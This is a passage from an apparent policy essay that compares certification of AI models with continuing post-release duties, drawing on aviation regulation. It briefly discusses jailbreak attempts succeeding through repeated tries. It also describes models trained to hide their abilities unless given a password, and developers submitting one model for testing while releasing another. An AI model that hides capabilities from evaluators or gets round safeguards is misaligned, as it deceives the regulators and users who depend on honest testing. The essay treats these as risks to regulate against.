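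The first column follows *Certified Safe*, and a legislature could fill its gaps by adding the duties in the second column. Certification would also begin before training, so it could cover a model that a developer used only internally. Continuing duties could cover such a model only if the law applied them from the developer's first use of it.

Duties limited to the copies a developer hosts would be the easiest to enforce, because the developer could always change or stop those copies. But if the software agent that misuses passwords ran both on the developer's computers and on a customer's closed system, the developer would have to correct only the first copy, although both had the same defect. It could also avoid the duties by having a cloud company host the model. The developer needs control of a copy only to install the correction. It can investigate a defect, warn customers and prepare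 new weights wherever the model runs, as Airbus designs repairs for aircraft it does not fly.

### No agreed standard to certify against

A regulator can't certify a model as safe unless it knows which requirements the model must meet. *Certified Safe* concedes that each kind of release would need different requirements, and that most AI tests become too easy within a few years. A list of known dangers may also omit the one that matters, or miss an accident in which several safeguards fail together. The FAA can limit the expected casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for most risks from AI.

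A regulator could respond to this objection by setting a level of risk that is clearly unacceptable and requiring developers to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This would only partly answer the objection to certification, because it would still leave a lot to judgement.

The objection is weaker against continuing duties. To order a correction, a regulator needs evidence of one dangerous behaviour, not proof that the rest of the model is safe. EASA ordered airlines to change the software in the A320's flight computer without having a complete theory of the computer. Governments and developers would still need some agreement on which behaviours are dangerous enough to require correction, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed.

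### Deliberate misuse

Aviation's risk calculations mostly concern parts that fail by accident, whereas someone attacking an AI model will look for its weaknesses and use them repeatedly. If a way around the safeguards works once in 1,000 attempts, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then share the result. Making a developer answer for what criminals do with its product may seem unfair.

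But a developer can be responsible for its safeguards without being responsible for every crime committed with its model. Williams and colleagues describe an existing EU rule of this kind, under which suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. A developer could similarly be required to investigate reported ways around its safeguards and fix the serious ones, and would be at fault if it ignored them.

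This works best for hosted models, but Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could encourage widespread surveillance, especially if developers had to store conversations for long periods. The law would need to limit what developers could keep and for what purposes.

### Models replaced within months

An airliner may fly for thirty years, which gives its designer time to recover the cost of certification, but a frontier model may lead its competitors for less than a year. According to *Certified Safe*, the median review of a new drug in the United States took 11 months in 2022. A review of that length could use up most of a model's commercial life.

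*Certified Safe* proposes saving time by starting the review during training and reusing tests from earlier models. It also argues that developers are easier to discipline because they replace their models often. A company that cheats on one approval will soon need another, and the regulator can examine the next model more strictly. Aircraft manufacturers need new approvals much less often, which *Certified Safe* suggests may help explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA over the 737 MAX.

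Continuing duties need less time before release, and a model can accumulate a lot of operating experience in a short life. At a million tasks a day, it completes about 180 million in six months. It is difficult to act on that experience quickly enough. Taking the three months that EASA encourages for analysing an aircraft defect would use up half of those six months. The analysis would still be useful if the next model had the same defect or customers kept running the old one, so a developer's duties should not end just because it has released a successor.

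### Power over customers and rivals

Duties to monitor and control a model could give its developer more power over the companies that depend on it. Williams and colleagues expect that developers might prohibit all modifications to protect themselves, which would block useful products as well as dangerous ones. A developer could also cite safety when cutting off a customer that competes with it.

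Certification could add to the advantage of large companies, since they can afford it more easily. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem because few companies can train a frontier model and the government could subsidise new entrants. But it also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model at its certification threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If that happened and the threshold stayed the same, many small companies would need certificates.

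The best reply is that a duty to find and correct defects need not include the power to decide who may use the model. As in aviation, the law could leave compulsory withdrawals to a public authority. It could also forbid developers to use safety reports for commercial purposes. In an emergency, the developer of a hosted model would need to be able to suspend access before the authority had decided, but the law could require it to justify the suspension to the authority within a few days. These rules would apply only when the developer claimed to be acting for safety, so ordinary contract disputes would remain.

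### A developer judging its own defects

A developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose from admitting that the model is dangerous. Boeing's handling of the MD-11 bearings and the 737 MAX shows that a designer can seriously misjudge a problem or conceal it. Both aircraft had type certificates, so prior approval does not remove the conflict of interest.

An AI developer might also find deception easier. It could submit one model for testing and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password. To counter this, *Certified Safe* proposes giving the regulator full access, private tests and technical means of checking that the model in use is the approved one. It also proposes protecting whistleblowers, because insiders can reveal what tests miss. Volkswagen's software concealed the emissions of 11 million vehicles, and the company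 admitted the deception only after an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told regulators.

These measures require a regulator with enough expertise to question the developer. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, while only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, according to *Certified Safe*. Outside auditors could help, as Kierans and colleagues propose, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees may hesitate to criticise it.

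A simpler protection is to have hosts and deployers report serious failures directly to the authority as well as to the developer. The authority could then notice a pattern that the developer had dismissed. This takes much less work than re-examining every model and would be useful under any of the three designs.

### Copies beyond recall

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they propose for developers are impractical once a model's weights are public. Developers could not then correct every copy, so a law requiring them to might in effect ban publishing weights.

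Part of the answer is to keep better track of unpublished copies. EU food companies must know who supplied each product and which businesses they sold it to, so that they can trace contamination. Williams and colleagues suggest applying this idea to AI. A developer could keep a list of the customers that hold its weights, and each modifier could record which version it started from. The developer could then at least warn everyone on the list.

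For published weights, the most useful duties come before release. The developer should test what the model can do with its safeguards deliberately removed, since someone will probably remove them. If the result would be dangerous enough, the developer should keep the weights private rather than rely on a later warning. Requiring a regulator's approval has its clearest advantage over continuing duties here, because a developer can still correct a mistake after releasing a hosted model, but not after publishing the weights.
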